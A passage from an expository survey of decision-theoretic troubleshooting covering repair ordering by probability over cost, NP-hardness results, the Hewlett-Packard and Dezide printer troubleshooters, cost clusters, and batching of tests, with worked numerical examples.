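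The updating P-over-C rule chooses only among repairs, and its guarantee holds only relative to other sequences of repairs. When questions are available, ignoring them can multiply the expected cost by an arbitrarily large factor. Suppose a device has eight equally likely faults, each with its own repair at a cost of 8, and three questions that cost 1 each and together identify the fault. Asking all three and making one repair costs 11. Trying the repairs in turn takes 4.5 attempts on average, for an expected cost of 36. The ratio between the two costs grows with the number of faults.

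The results on these nine models show that a program can come very close to the optimum on realistic printer problems without planning everything in advance. They are weaker evidence about larger problems, because the comparison needed exact solutions and so could include only models small enough to solve. A model with more questions also has more combinations that a short look-ahead might miss.

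The models also came from a single type of device, and the same project developed the method and ran the comparison. Both strategies used the experts' probabilities, so the test measured only the cost of imperfect planning, not the cost to a user when the experts had misjudged a fault or left it out.

### Why questions make the problem hard

Overlapping actions make troubleshooting NP-hard. Questions do too, even when every fault has its own perfectly reliable repair. Lín shows this using the problem of building an optimal decision tree, which Hyafil and Rivest proved NP-hard in 1976.

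In that problem, an unknown item must be identified from a list with known probabilities, using the fewest yes-or-no tests on average from a given set. A good test often splits the remaining items roughly in half, but the available tests may divide them in awkward, overlapping ways, so the test that looks best now may leave groups that the other tests separate badly.

Lín turns this into a troubleshooting problem as follows:

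1. For each item, create a fault with the same probability.
2. For each test, create a question that costs 1 and has the same answers.
3. Give each fault its own reliable repair. All repairs have the same cost C, which is 1 divided by the probability of the least likely fault.

Repairs are now so expensive that guessing never lowers the expected cost. Suppose the repairer is about to try a repair while more than one fault is still possible. Some question can distinguish the fault it would fix from another possible fault. Asking that question first adds a cost of 1 only when the repair would have worked, and it saves the full repair cost C whenever the answer rules the repair out. Such an answer has probability at least 1/C, so the average saving is at least 1, which is more than the average extra cost.

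An optimal strategy therefore asks questions until it has identified the fault and then makes one repair. Its expected cost is

ECR = average number of questions + C.

Since C is the same for every such strategy, the lowest-cost strategy contains the lowest-cost decision tree. A fast method for troubleshooting with questions would also solve the decision-tree problem, so troubleshooting with questions is NP-hard.

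Lín also states a much stronger result, that unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a strategy within a factor of c log n of the optimum, where n is the number of faults and c is a certain constant. Chakaravarthy and colleagues proved this limit for decision trees in 2011, but Lín's 2013 proof fails to extend it to troubleshooting.

The difficulty is in the last step. If an algorithm's decision tree uses at least r · log n times as many questions as the best tree, for some constant r, the proof concludes that the ratio of the repair costs is at least

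r · log n / (1 + C).

It then treats 1 / (1 + C) as a constant. But the least likely of n faults has a probability of at most 1/n, so C is at least n, and the expression shrinks towards zero as n grows. The ratio is always at least 1, so the result gives no information when n is large.

More careful algebra would not fix the argument, because the troubleshooting problems used in it are easy to approximate. If every question rules out at least one remaining fault, the repairer needs at most n − 1 questions, which is less than C. Any such strategy costs less than 2C in total, and the best one costs more than C, so even a poor choice of such questions is within a factor of 2 of the optimum. If each question in the eight-fault example could test for only one fault, the average number of questions would rise by 46 per cent, from 3 to 4.375, but the total cost would rise only from 11 to 12.375.

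Lín also claims that when faults are equally likely, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor below 4. This claim depends on the same step and fails for the same reason. The abstract of Lín's journal version (2014) states that approximation is NP-hard for several variants of troubleshooting, but gives no factors.

Finding the cheapest strategy with questions is therefore known to be NP-hard, but the 2013 proof does not establish the logarithmic limit. If the actions overlap, the limit of 4 from min-sum set cover still applies, because a problem without questions is a special case of one that allows them. If every fault has its own repair, the construction with expensive repairs cannot rule out a method that comes within a factor of 2 of the optimum.

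### An easy case from 1956

Some troubleshooting problems that include questions are easy to solve. *Optimal Sequential Testing*, a 1956 RAND paper by Selmer Johnson, deals with the order in which to test and repair the parts of a complicated machine to minimise the expected delay after a breakdown. Hakansson (1967), in *An Adaptive Method of Test Selection in System Development*, restates the model in terms of money and applies it to the final checks on new military equipment.

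The repairer follows a fixed routine. If the machine does not work, the repairer removes a part and tests it. If the part works, the repairer puts it back. If it is faulty, the repairer fixes it, puts it back and tests the whole machine again. The routine ends as soon as the machine works. Parts fail independently, so more than one may be faulty.

Suppose a part works with probability p, and removing, testing and replacing it costs B in total. Comparing neighbouring parts, as in the proof of the P-over-C rule, shows that the repairer should test them in increasing order of

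p · B / (1 − p).

A part that is cheap to test and likely to be faulty has a low value and comes early. The repairer can skip testing the last part, because it must be faulty if all the others work and the machine still fails. The algorithm therefore sorts the parts, calculates the effect of moving each one to the end, and makes the move that gives the lowest expected cost.

According to Lín, the whole procedure takes roughly n log n steps for n parts. It is much easier than the general problem because each test concerns only one part. The repairer never has to choose between questions that divide the possible faults in different ways, the choice that makes decision trees hard. The sorted order is the best for this routine, but another routine could sometimes be cheaper. Hakansson gives conditions under which no other routine is cheaper.

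### From Hewlett-Packard to Dezide

Hewlett-Packard applied for a US patent on its printer troubleshooter in July 1999 and for a European one a year later. The European application, *Automated diagnosis of printer systems using bayesian networks* by Skaanning, Jensen and colleagues, lists researchers from the SACSO project among the inventors. In 2001, the company spun off its Aalborg research unit as an independent firm, Dezide, which took over development of the software.

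Ottosen, who worked in the unit as a student and became a partner in Dezide, describes the version that Hewlett-Packard offered to its customers. The printer sends an error code to the user's computer, which starts the troubleshooter. The program may first collect information about the system automatically, so that the user has fewer questions to answer. It can also fix certain software problems itself.

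After a successful session, the program sends a report to a central server, which uses these reports to update the model. Users' computers then download the new version automatically. Learning only from successful sessions could make the faults that the program already handles well look more common than they are. Ottosen calls the system very successful but gives no figures for its effect on repair times or service costs.

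Dezide soon found uses for the software beyond printers. Skaanning (2004) reports in *First Commercial Bayesian Software for Intelligent Troubleshooting and Diagnostics* that the Danish telephone company TDC used it for problems with internet connections and email, Telenor for network routers, and SAS for common IT problems. The company had eight employees at the time and was also working on bridge maintenance and wind turbine diagnosis. Its program chose each step based on the previous answers, the probability that the step would help and the step's cost, which could include risk as well as time and money. Users could skip a question they could not answer or jump to another step.

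Dezide still sells troubleshooting software based on Bayesian networks. Its exhibitor profile, *EFFICIENT troubleshooting*, lists Siemens Gamesa, Atlas Copco, Liebherr and IBA as partners of more than ten years, and claims that customers' technicians can solve complex problems up to 70 per cent faster. That is the seller's own best-case figure, not an average. The long partnerships are better evidence that industrial companies find the method useful.

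## A machine that must be opened before it can be repaired

Each step in troubleshooting a printer usually costs the same whenever the owner takes it. With larger equipment, a technician may have to take something apart to reach the part that needs work. Ottosen gives the example of a car that will not start. The mechanic opens the bonnet to change the spark plugs and, if that doesn't help, can work on the battery without opening the bonnet again. Whichever repair comes first includes the cost of opening the bonnet, so neither repair has a constant cost.

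In the model Langseth and Jensen proposed in 2001, a cost cluster is a group of actions that become available only after the mechanic has paid a shared opening cost. The opening cost includes the cost of closing the cluster, since the mechanic must eventually close it. The mechanic also has inside information, meaning that he or she can see whether a repair worked without first closing the cluster. Machines that must be closed for every test are a harder case. The other assumptions of basic troubleshooting still hold.

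### Why sorting single actions fails

The simplest method is to ignore the opening cost and sort the actions as before, but this can miss the order with the lowest expected cost. Suppose action A works with probability 0.5 and costs 1, and B works with probability 0.2 and costs 2. Action C works with probability 0.3 and costs 1, but it is behind a cover that costs 2.1 to open and close. Sorting by probability over cost gives A, C, B, with an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 3.1 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.95. The order A, B, C has an expected cost of 2.93.

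Adding the opening cost to each action behind the cover doesn't work either. In another of Ottosen's examples, all four actions cost 1. A and B are outside and work with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1. C and D are behind the same cover as before and work with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. With the opening cost added, C has an efficiency of 0.3 / 3.1 ≈ 0.097, just below B's 0.1. This ranking gives the order A, B, C, D, which has an expected cost of 3.35, but A, C, D, B has an expected cost of 3.26. C's adjusted efficiency omits the benefit of opening the cover for D too, which then costs only 1 and is twice as efficient as B.

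### The efficiency of a cluster

The opening cost has to be shared among the actions that justify it. Ottosen and Jensen define the efficiency of a cluster as the best ratio that any subset of its actions can achieve:

efficiency of cluster = max over subsets M of (Σ P) / (opening cost + Σ C), with both sums taken over the actions in M.

For the cover above, C alone gives 0.097, but C and D together give 0.5 / 4.1 ≈ 0.122. That is higher than B's 0.1, so the mechanic should open the cover before trying B.

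A cluster with ten actions has 1,023 non-empty subsets, but there is no need to check them all. It is enough to add the actions in decreasing order of efficiency and stop when the ratio starts to fall. Suppose the actions chosen so far have a total probability P and a total cost C, including the opening cost. Adding an action with probability p and cost c changes the ratio from P/C to (P + p)/(C + c). Multiplying out shows that

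(P + p)/(C + c) > P/C exactly when p/c > P/C.

An exam mark affects an average in the same way, raising it only if the mark is above the average. Every action in the best subset must therefore be at least as efficient as the subset's ratio, or removing it would raise the ratio. Every action left out must be less efficient than that ratio, or it could be added without lowering the ratio. So the best subset consists of the actions at the top of the sorted list. Once an action lowers the ratio, the actions after it can only lower it further, because they are no more efficient than that action.

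### Six actions and two covers

Ottosen and Jensen illustrate the method with six actions that cost 1 each. A1 and A2 are freely accessible. B1 and B2 are behind a cover that costs 2 to open, and C1 and C2 are behind another that costs 1 to open.

| Action | Chance of success | Efficiency with the opening cost added | Efficiency of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | |
| A2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | |
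| B1 | 0.20 | 0.067 | 0.075 |
| B2 | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.075 |
| C1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| C2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

In both clusters, the best subset contains both actions. For cluster C, the ratio rises from 0.25 / 2 = 0.125 to 0.45 / 3 = 0.15, and for cluster B it rises from 0.20 / 3 ≈ 0.067 to 0.30 / 4 = 0.075. Cluster C is more efficient than either free action, so the mechanic opens it first. The full order is C1, C2, A1, A2, B1, B2, and its expected cost is

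2 + 0.75 + 0.55 + 0.41 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.10 = 4.71.

The plain P-over-C rule sorts by the third column of the table. It gives A1, C1, A2, C2, B1, B2, with an expected cost of

1 + 1.72 + 0.61 + 0.50 + 0.90 + 0.10 = 4.83.

This rule makes two mistakes. First, it includes the cost of opening the cover in C2's cost even after the cover has been opened for C1, so it puts A2 ahead of C2. Correcting this alone lowers the expected cost to 4.74. Second, it tries A1 before opening cluster C, because C1 is less efficient than A1 when considered alone. This accounts for the remaining 0.03 of excess cost.

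### The algorithm for separate clusters

When no cluster is inside another, the whole method is as follows:

1. Sort the actions in each cluster by efficiency, ignoring the opening cost.
2. Find each cluster's best subset and its efficiency.
3. Make one list of all the free actions, all the closed clusters, and the actions that are not in their cluster's best subset.
4. Repeatedly take the most efficient item on the list. If it is a cluster, open it and perform its best subset in order of efficiency.

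An action outside its cluster's best subset is always less efficient than the cluster, so the cluster will already be open when the action's turn comes.

Langseth and Jensen proposed this algorithm as a heuristic, and Ottosen and Jensen proved that it is optimal. The proof divides a sequence into blocks, unbroken runs of actions from the same cluster. A block's efficiency is its total probability of success divided by its total cost, including any opening cost. The full cost counts, even though the mechanic may finish partway through the block, because if the fault is fixed in the next block, the mechanic has already incurred the full cost of this one. Swapping two neighbouring blocks from different clusters doesn't change the cost of either, so the argument for swapping single actions also works for blocks. In an optimal sequence, each block is therefore at least as efficient as the next.

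It remains to prove that the mechanic should perform the whole best subset before leaving the cluster. Suppose an optimal sequence leaves out an action X from the best subset and returns to it later. The cluster is already open, so X incurs no opening cost, and X is more efficient than the block that opened the cluster. But efficiency cannot rise from one block to the next in an optimal sequence, so X cannot be more efficient than an earlier block. This is a contradiction unless the efficiencies are tied, in which case the mechanic can reorder the actions without changing the expected cost. Each cluster's best subset can therefore be treated as a single action, and sorting by efficiency works again.

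Once the actions are sorted, finding the best subsets takes one pass through the lists. The list in step 3 can be a priority queue, a data structure that gives quick access to the best remaining item. The total time is therefore proportional to n log n, as in basic troubleshooting.

Ottosen contrasts this with a 2001 approach by Skaanning and Vomlel, which represents a compartment as one virtual action whose cost is the expected cost of a complete troubleshooting model for that compartment. Their approach is more general because the model can include questions and overlapping repairs. But it only roughly approximates the efficiency of the virtual action and the number of repairs to try before leaving the compartment. For independent actions, the best subset gives both values exactly.

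### Clusters inside clusters

A cover may have another cover behind it. Suppose opening a casing costs 1 and gives access to repairs B1 and B2, which work with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. Opening a box inside the casing costs another 1 and gives access to repairs C1 and C2, which work with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. Each of these four repairs costs 1. A fifth repair, outside the casing, costs 4 and works with probability 0.2.

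The algorithm for separate clusters would treat the box as a cluster with an opening cost of 2 and an efficiency of 0.5 / 4 = 0.125. The casing has an efficiency of only 0.1, so the mechanic would go straight to the box. Trying C1, C2, B1, B2 and then the outside repair has an expected cost of 5.3. But B1 is available once the casing is open, and trying it before opening the box lowers the expected cost to 5.2.

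Ottosen and Jensen solve this problem by working outwards from the innermost clusters. They find the best subset of an innermost cluster and combine it with opening the cluster into one compound action. They add this compound action to the surrounding cluster's list of actions, and repeat until only one list is left. In the example, the box becomes a compound action with an efficiency of 0.5 / 3 ≈ 0.167. This is lower than B1's 0.2, so the casing's compound action starts with B1.

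A larger example from Ottosen can be pictured as a machine with a front panel, a gearbox behind the panel, and a separate cabinet.

| Place | Opening cost | Repairs (chance of success, cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | none | A1 (0.10, 1), A2 (0.05, 1) |
| Front panel | 1 | A3 (0.20, 1), A4 (0.15, 2) |
| Gearbox, behind the panel | 10 | A7 (0.25, 1), A8 (0.10, 1) |
| Cabinet | 5 | A5 (0.10, 1), A6 (0.05, 2) |

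The folding goes as follows:

1. In the gearbox, A7 alone gives 0.25 / 11 ≈ 0.023, and A7 and A8 together give 0.35 / 12 ≈ 0.029. Both go into a compound action, which joins A3 and A4 behind the panel.
2. In the cabinet, A5 alone gives 0.10 / 6 ≈ 0.017, and adding A6 gives 0.15 / 8 ≈ 0.019. Both go into a compound action on the outside list.
3. Behind the panel, A3 alone gives 0.20 / 2 = 0.10. Adding A4 would lower this to 0.35 / 4 ≈ 0.088, so the panel's compound action contains only A3. A4 and the gearbox join the outside list separately.
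4. The outside list, sorted by efficiency, is now A1 (0.10), the panel with A3 (0.10), A4 (0.075), A2 (0.05), the gearbox (0.029) and the cabinet (0.019).

This plan has an expected cost of 11.50. A mechanic who opened the cabinet before the gearbox, because it is cheaper to open, would pay 12.50 on average.

The proof of optimality also uses the fact that when we combine groups of actions from separate compartments, the ratio of the combined probability to the combined cost lies between the lowest and highest of the separate ratios. A mixture therefore never has a higher ratio than the best compound action from a single compartment, so we can process each compartment before the one around it and still get an optimal result.

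Folding does not take much longer than sorting. The algorithm sorts every cluster once and then moves only compound actions outwards, keeping the leftover actions in priority queues that it merges as it goes. By contrast, trying every combination of points at which the clusters could be opened would soon become impractical, since 30 actions and five clusters give up to 142,506 combinations.

This speed matters most when a program also asks questions. The myopic rule needs a new sequence of repairs for every possible answer, usually while the user waits. Exact searches such as AO∗ benefit too, because they can use one sorted sequence in place of any part of the tree that contains only actions. Ottosen and Jensen's paper is purely theoretical, so it gives no evidence of how much a cluster-aware order would reduce expected cost on real machines. In their six-action example, the reduction compared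 with plain P-over-C is about 2.5 per cent.

### More than one way in

Now suppose the mechanic can also reach the gearbox through the cabinet, and opening it from there costs only 2. An optimal plan will open the gearbox by only one of the two routes. Ottosen therefore suggests making a separate tree for each route, solving each with the folding algorithm, and choosing the cheaper plan. The plan that goes through the panel still has an expected cost of 11.50. In the plan that goes through the cabinet, the mechanic does the first four repairs in the same order as before, then opens the cabinet, tries A5, opens the gearbox, tries A7 and A8, and finishes with A6. This plan has an expected cost of 9.20.

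We can rule out the panel route without solving its tree, because opening the gearbox from that side costs 10, while opening the cabinet and then the gearbox costs only 7. But this shortcut won't always be available, and the number of trees grows exponentially with the number of compartments that have several routes. Ten compartments with two routes each give 1,024 trees, and twenty give more than a million. Ottosen expected few compartments in real machines to have several routes, but left open whether a fast general method exists.

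Lín answered this in 2013 with another reduction from min-sum set cover, the problem behind the hardness of overlapping repairs. This time, every fault has its own repair, and only the access routes overlap. The construction is as follows:

1. For each of the n elements, create a fault with probability 1/n and a repair that always cures it. Put each repair in its own inner compartment, so that opening the compartment and making the repair costs 1 in total.
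2. For each set, create an empty outer compartment that costs c to open, where c is very large.
3. Let each outer compartment give access to the inner compartments of all the elements in its set.

After opening an outer compartment, the mechanic should try every repair it makes accessible before paying c again. The repairs themselves cost (n + 1)/2 on average in any order, so the expected cost is

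The expected cost of repair is ECR = (n + 1)/2 + (c/n) · Σ_u (position of the first outer compartment that gives access to u), where the sum runs over all elements u.

Min-sum set cover minimises exactly this sum. For example, a machine might have four equally likely faults and three outer panels that cost 10 each. Panel X gives access to repairs 1 and 2, Y to 2 and 3, and Z to 3 and 4. Opening X and then Z has an expected cost of 2.5 + (10/4) × (1 + 1 + 2 + 2) = 17.50. Starting with Y leaves repairs 1 and 4 behind different panels, so the positions add up to 7 and the expected cost is 20.

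Finding the best plan is therefore NP-hard. Lín also shows that the yes-or-no version of the problem, whether any plan has an expected cost of at most a given amount, is NP-complete, which means that it is both NP-hard and in NP. It is in NP because a computer can quickly calculate the expected cost of a proposed plan and compare it with that amount.

As with min-sum set cover, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a plan within any factor below 4 of the optimum unless P equals NP, even with only two layers of compartments. Lín's proof for questions failed because too much of the cost was the same in every plan. Here that part of the cost is (n + 1)/2, and c can be made as large as necessary. For example, if c is 100(n + 1), an algorithm within a factor of 3.9 of the optimum for the machine would give one within a factor of 3.915 for min-sum set cover, which is impossible unless P equals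 NP.

### What makes a tree easy

In a tree, there is only one way to reach each compartment. Any two covers either give access to no repairs in common, or one is inside the other. The mechanic can therefore work out the best compound action for a compartment once, and nothing that happens elsewhere in the machine will change it.

This independence is lost when a repair can be reached by more than one route. In the example with three panels, opening Y gives access to two new repairs at the start, but only one if X is already open. The repairs in this example don't overlap, but the value of opening a panel still depends on which others are open, just as the value of an overlapping repair depends on which others have failed.

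### Opening a cover as a job

Cost clusters also fit Smith's scheduling problem, with repairs as jobs, their costs as processing times and their success probabilities as weights. Opening a cover is a job with zero weight, because it can't fix anything. The only addition to Smith's problem is that this job must come before the repairs behind the cover.

Lín (2011), in *Extensions of Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, was the first in the troubleshooting literature to use results from scheduling. Lín shows that when some repairs must follow others, finding the best order is NP-hard in general but takes polynomial time for some structures. Happach, Hellerstein and Lidbetter (2020), in *A General Framework for Approximating Min Sum Ordering Problems*, credit Horn with a polynomial-time algorithm for tree-shaped rules, already known in 1972. Ottosen and Jensen wrote in 2010 that nobody had found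 an efficient optimal algorithm for nested clusters, but with this translation, Horn's algorithm solves them.

A job in a tree has at most one direct predecessor, but in other structures it can have several, and then it matters whether the job needs all of them or just one. A mechanic may have to remove both a seat and a hose to reach a fuel pump, but in a machine with several routes to a part, opening any one of the outer panels is enough.

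Finding the best order is NP-hard when a job needs all its predecessors, but an algorithm can come within a factor of 2 of the minimum cost. It builds on a 1975 result by Sidney, who showed that every optimal schedule follows a certain division of the jobs into groups. The first group has the highest ratio of total weight to total time among groups that include all their predecessors. The next group has the highest ratio among the jobs that remain, and so on. This extends the idea of cluster efficiency to more complicated rules. Ordering the jobs within each group is the hard part, but Happach and colleagues report that any permitted order that keeps the groups in sequence costs at most twice the minimum.

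When any one predecessor is enough, the best possible guarantee is weaker. Happach and Schulz (2020), in *Approximation Algorithms and LP Relaxations for Scheduling Problems*, gave the first constant-factor algorithm for two layers of jobs, the structure Lín used to prove hardness. Its factor is 4, which matches Lín's limit for this structure. The algorithm repeatedly takes the group of available jobs with the highest ratio of weight to time, then recalculates. In the example with three panels, each panel and its two repairs together have the same ratio, 0.5 / 12 ≈ 0.042, so the algorithm might start with Y. The expected cost would then be 20 instead of 17.50, about 14 per cent more than necessary.

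Happach and colleagues extend the factor of 4 to machines with more layers, provided that there is at most one path from any job to any other. A compartment may still have several entrances, as long as they don't lead back to the same closed cover. Their proof uses the same geometric argument as for the updating P-over-C rule, with a group of jobs in place of a single repair. If finding the best group is too hard, an algorithm that comes within a factor α of the best ratio gives a plan within a factor 4α of the optimum.

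Search theorists have studied a closely related problem, in which a searcher explores a network outwards from a starting point and incurs the cost of each connection only once. If compartments are places and panels are connections, this describes a machine whose panels can be opened from either side. Happach and colleagues cite a 2021 algorithm by Hermans and others that comes within a factor of 8 of the optimum for any such network.

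Combining the two kinds of rule makes the problem much harder. Suppose the only useful repair requires every inner compartment to be open, and each compartment has several possible entrances. If only the outer panels cost anything to open, and they all cost the same, the mechanic has to find the smallest set of panels that gives access to every compartment. This is the set cover problem. Unless P equals NP, the best possible guarantee for it grows with the logarithm of the number of compartments. Happach and Schulz still give a useful guarantee when there are two layers and few alternatives. In their setting, a job may need all its predecessors within its own layer, but an inner job needs only one from the outer layer. Their algorithm comes within a factor of just over twice the largest number of alternative entrances of the optimum, which is just over 4 for a machine with at most two ways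 into any compartment.

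## A device that is costly to test after each repair

In all the cases so far, the repairer can see for free whether each repair has worked. But testing a large machine may mean restarting a production line or taking a vehicle out on the road. If a test costs more than the repairs, making several repairs before testing can be cheaper. Ottosen and Jensen (2010) study this problem in *When To Test?* and keep the other assumptions of basic troubleshooting.

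A plan is now a sequence of blocks. The repairer makes every repair in a block, tests the device, and starts the next block only if the device is still broken. If a test costs T, and Ri is the probability that the device is still broken at the start of block i, then

ECR = Σ Ri · (cost of the repairs in block i + T), summed over all blocks.

The order within a block makes no difference, because the repairer pays for the whole block anyway.

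Suppose two repairs each cost 1 and have a 0.5 probability of fixing the problem, and each test costs T. Testing after each repair has an expected cost of (1 + T) + 0.5 × (1 + T) = 1.5 + 1.5T. Making both repairs and testing once costs 2 + T. Postponing the test therefore lowers the expected cost when T is greater than 1. If T is 3, for example, the expected cost falls from 6 to 5.

### Two greedy rules

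Suppose the repairer plans to make repair A, test, and then make repair B. Leaving out the test saves T if the device is still broken after A, but wastes the cost of B if A has already fixed it. It is therefore worth leaving out when

T · P(still broken after A) > cost of B · P(A fixes the device).

Ottosen and Jensen's first greedy rule takes the repairs in order of efficiency and leaves out every test that meets this condition. It can make blocks too long, because it takes account of only the last repair before each test. Suppose T is 10, and A1, A2 and A3 work with probabilities 0.61, 0.21 and 0.18 and cost 1, 5 and 3. The rule first puts A1 and A2 in a block. Adding A3 would save 10 × 0.18 = 1.80 on average, but would waste 3 × 0.82 = 2.46, because A3 is unnecessary if either A1 or A2 has worked. The rule includes only the waste when A2 has worked, 3 × 0.21 = 0.63, so it adds A3. The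 single block costs 19, while making A1 and A3, testing, and then making A2 if necessary costs 14 + 0.21 × 15 = 17.15 on average.

The second greedy rule treats the test cost T like the cost of opening a cluster. Each block is the group of remaining repairs with the highest ratio of success probability to total cost, including T, just as for a cluster's best subset. This rule can also make blocks too long. Suppose T is 1, and B1, B2 and B3 work with probabilities 0.35, 0.50 and 0.15 and cost 2, 3 and 1. B1 and B2 together have a ratio of 0.85 / 6 ≈ 0.142, and adding B3 raises it to 1 / 7 ≈ 0.143. The rule therefore puts all three in one block, which costs 7. Testing before B3 reduces the expected cost to 6 + 0.15 × 2 = 6.30. In a cluster with inside information, the mechanic can stop as soon as a repair works, but here the mechanic has to pay for the whole block.

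### Cutting a fixed order

If the order of the repairs is fixed, the repairer only has to decide where to test. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to cut a sequence of n repairs into blocks, which is more than two billion for 32 repairs. But the best way to cut the rest of a sequence doesn't depend on how the earlier part was cut, so a program can work backwards and solve each remaining part only once.

In one of Ottosen and Jensen's examples, a test costs 1. A1, A2, A3 and A4 work with probabilities 0.24, 0.42, 0.20 and 0.14 and cost 1, 3, 1 and 19. The calculation goes as follows:

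1. The repairer reaches A4 with probability 0.14. This repair and its test contribute 0.14 × 20 = 2.80 to the expected cost.
2. The repairer reaches A3 with probability 0.34. Testing after A3 gives 0.34 × 2 + 2.80 = 3.48, compared with 7.14 for putting A3 and A4 in one block.
3. The repairer reaches A2 with probability 0.76. Testing straight after A2 gives 0.76 × 4 + 3.48 = 6.52. Waiting until after A3 gives 6.60, and waiting until after A4 gives 18.24.
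4. At the start, testing after A1 gives 2 + 6.52 = 8.52. Waiting until after A2 gives 5 + 3.48 = 8.48, and longer first blocks cost more.

The best plan therefore leaves out only the test between A1 and A2.

Ottosen and Jensen's version of this method takes roughly n³ steps. Scheduling researchers already had a faster one. *The complexity of one-machine batching problems* (Albers and Brucker, 1993) treats each possible cut as a point and each block as a path between two points. Its algorithm finds the shortest route in time proportional to the number of points.

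### Choosing the order as well

Even the best cuts may not give the cheapest plan if the order is wrong. In the example with B1, B2 and B3, suppose T rises to 2. Sorting the repairs by P-over-C, with or without the test included in each repair's cost, and then cutting the sequence optimally gives an expected cost of 7.45. Doing repairs B2 and B3 first, testing, and then doing B1 gives an expected cost of 6 + 0.35 × 4 = 7.40.

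Ottosen and Jensen therefore add a third stage after sorting and cutting, which compares pairs of repairs in different blocks and swaps them if this lowers the expected cost. The number of repairs in each block stays the same. In the example, this stage starts with B1 and B2 in the first block, swaps B1 with B3, and reaches the optimum. A swap always helps if the later repair is cheaper and at least as likely to work.

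No such swap exists if a single order ranks the repairs both from most to least likely to work and from cheapest to most expensive. Ottosen and Jensen prove that cutting this order optimally gives the cheapest plan. For other models, they used a computer to find examples confirming that the heuristic can miss the optimum.

### How close the heuristics come

Ottosen and Jensen tested the methods on four artificial models with eight repairs each, the largest size for which they could find the optimum. They raised T in small steps from zero until the optimal plan had only one test. The table shows the average percentage by which each method exceeded the minimum expected cost. The last three methods start from the P-over-C order.

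| Efficiencies and costs of the repairs | Test after every repair | Highest-ratio blocks | Leave out tests greedily | Optimal cuts | Optimal cuts and swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar efficiencies, similar costs | 73.14 | 10.05 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Similar efficiencies, different costs | 54.71 | 9.01 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Different efficiencies, similar costs | 124.27 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
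| Different efficiencies, different costs | 162.80 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

Optimal cuts of the P-over-C order were never more than 0.7 per cent above the minimum. When the order was instead sorted with the test included in each repair's cost, the excess was up to 5 per cent, even after optimal cuts. The large figures for testing after every repair are partly due to the range of T, whose upper limit was between 4 and 79 times the cost of the most expensive repair. The excess would be much smaller for a cheap test.

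The experiment also included a real model from Dezide with 32 repairs. It was too large to solve exactly, so Ottosen and Jensen compared the other methods with optimal cuts followed by swaps. Highest-ratio blocks cost 0.14 per cent more on average, and leaving out tests greedily cost 3.14 per cent more. Optimal cuts without swaps cost at most 0.05 per cent more, which Ottosen and Jensen take as a sign that both methods were close to the optimum. This is weak evidence, because the swaps start from the plan with optimal cuts. Swapping hardly improved that plan, but a very different one might still be cheaper.

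### Reassembling the machine before each test

Some machines can't run with a cover off. Langseth and Jensen call the repairs behind such a cover a cost cluster without inside information. The mechanic must close the cluster to find out whether a repair has worked, and incurs the opening cost again to continue inside it.

Suppose both repairs from the first example are behind a cover that costs 2 to open and close, and the test itself is free. With inside information, meaning the device can be tested while the cover is open, the expected cost is 2 + 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.50. Without it, closing the cover to test after each repair has an expected cost of 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.50, and making both repairs before closing it costs 4. These last two figures would be the same if there were no cover and the test cost 2.

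When all the repairs are behind one cover, the problem is identical to that of postponed tests, with T as the cost of opening the cover. With several clusters, the cost of checking whether a repair worked depends on which covers are off, so the mechanic must also decide which repairs to group together.

### Batch scheduling

Ottosen and Jensen conjectured that choosing the order and the tests together is NP-hard. Lín proved this in 2011, and proved that troubleshooting with cost clusters without inside information is NP-hard too. The proofs rely on results from scheduling, where the corresponding problem is serial batching. A machine processes jobs in batches, one job after another, and needs a fixed setup time for each batch. A job counts as finished only when its whole batch is. As in Smith's scheduling problem, the aim is to minimise the weighted sum of the completion times.

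As in Smith's problem, processing times correspond to repair costs, and weights, divided by their total so that they add up to one, correspond to success probabilities. The setup time corresponds to the cost of a test. The cheapest repair plan then gives the best schedule, so a fast method for finding the cheapest plan with postponed tests would also solve serial batching.

Serial batching is NP-hard even when all its numbers are small. The proof uses the problem of dividing a list of numbers into groups of three with equal sums. A single cover turns postponed tests into a cluster problem, so the hardness extends to clusters without inside information.

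Lín's result rules out a fast exact method unless P equals NP, but not good approximations. Ottosen and Jensen gave no worst-case guarantee for their heuristics, but Bein, Noga and Wiegley (2007) had already proved one for batching. *Approximation for Batching via Priorities* proves that sorting the jobs by weight divided by time, then splitting the sorted list optimally into batches, comes within a factor of 2 of the minimum.

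The proof uses a rule for when to test. The repairer takes the repairs in P-over-C order and adds up the cost of those after the first in the current block. If the next repair would bring this sum above T, the repairer tests the device before making that repair, then starts a new block with it and resets the sum to zero.

Suppose a certain repair fixes the device, and let S be the cost of all the repairs up to and including it. The total cost under this rule has four parts:

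- The repairs up to that point cost S.
- Any later repairs in the same block cost at most T.
- The tests after earlier blocks cost at most S, because each one corresponds to a separate group of repairs that cost more than T.
- The test after the current block costs T.

The total is therefore at most 2(S + T). Every plan needs at least one test, and no order has a lower average S than the P-over-C order, so the optimal expected cost is at least the average of S + T. The rule's expected cost is therefore at most twice the optimum, and optimal cuts of the same order cost no more than the rule's. The argument also covers sessions in which every repair fails, if S is then the cost of all the repairs.

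The true limit may be much lower. Bein and colleagues found an example in which every plan that follows the P-over-C order costs at least 11 per cent more than the optimum. The example has a test that costs 1 and two repairs that cost 1 and about 3.45, with almost the same ratio of probability to cost. The cheaper repair has a slightly higher ratio, but the best plan starts with the more expensive one because it is more likely to make a second test unnecessary. Bein and colleagues conjecture that 11 per cent is the worst case for optimal cuts. A computer search over problems with up to six jobs found nothing worse.

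Lín (2015), in *Scheduling results applicable to decision-theoretic troubleshooting*, shows that several other troubleshooting problems are also equivalent to well-studied scheduling problems. Stern, Kalech and Shinitzky (2016), in *Implementing Troubleshooting with Batch Repair*, design methods for repairing components in batches when both starting a repair and testing afterwards add to the cost. In their experiments, batch repairs cost less than single repairs. *Batch repair actions for automated troubleshooting* (2020) reports the same advantage on electronic circuits and a set of physiotherapy problems.

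### Faults that come and go

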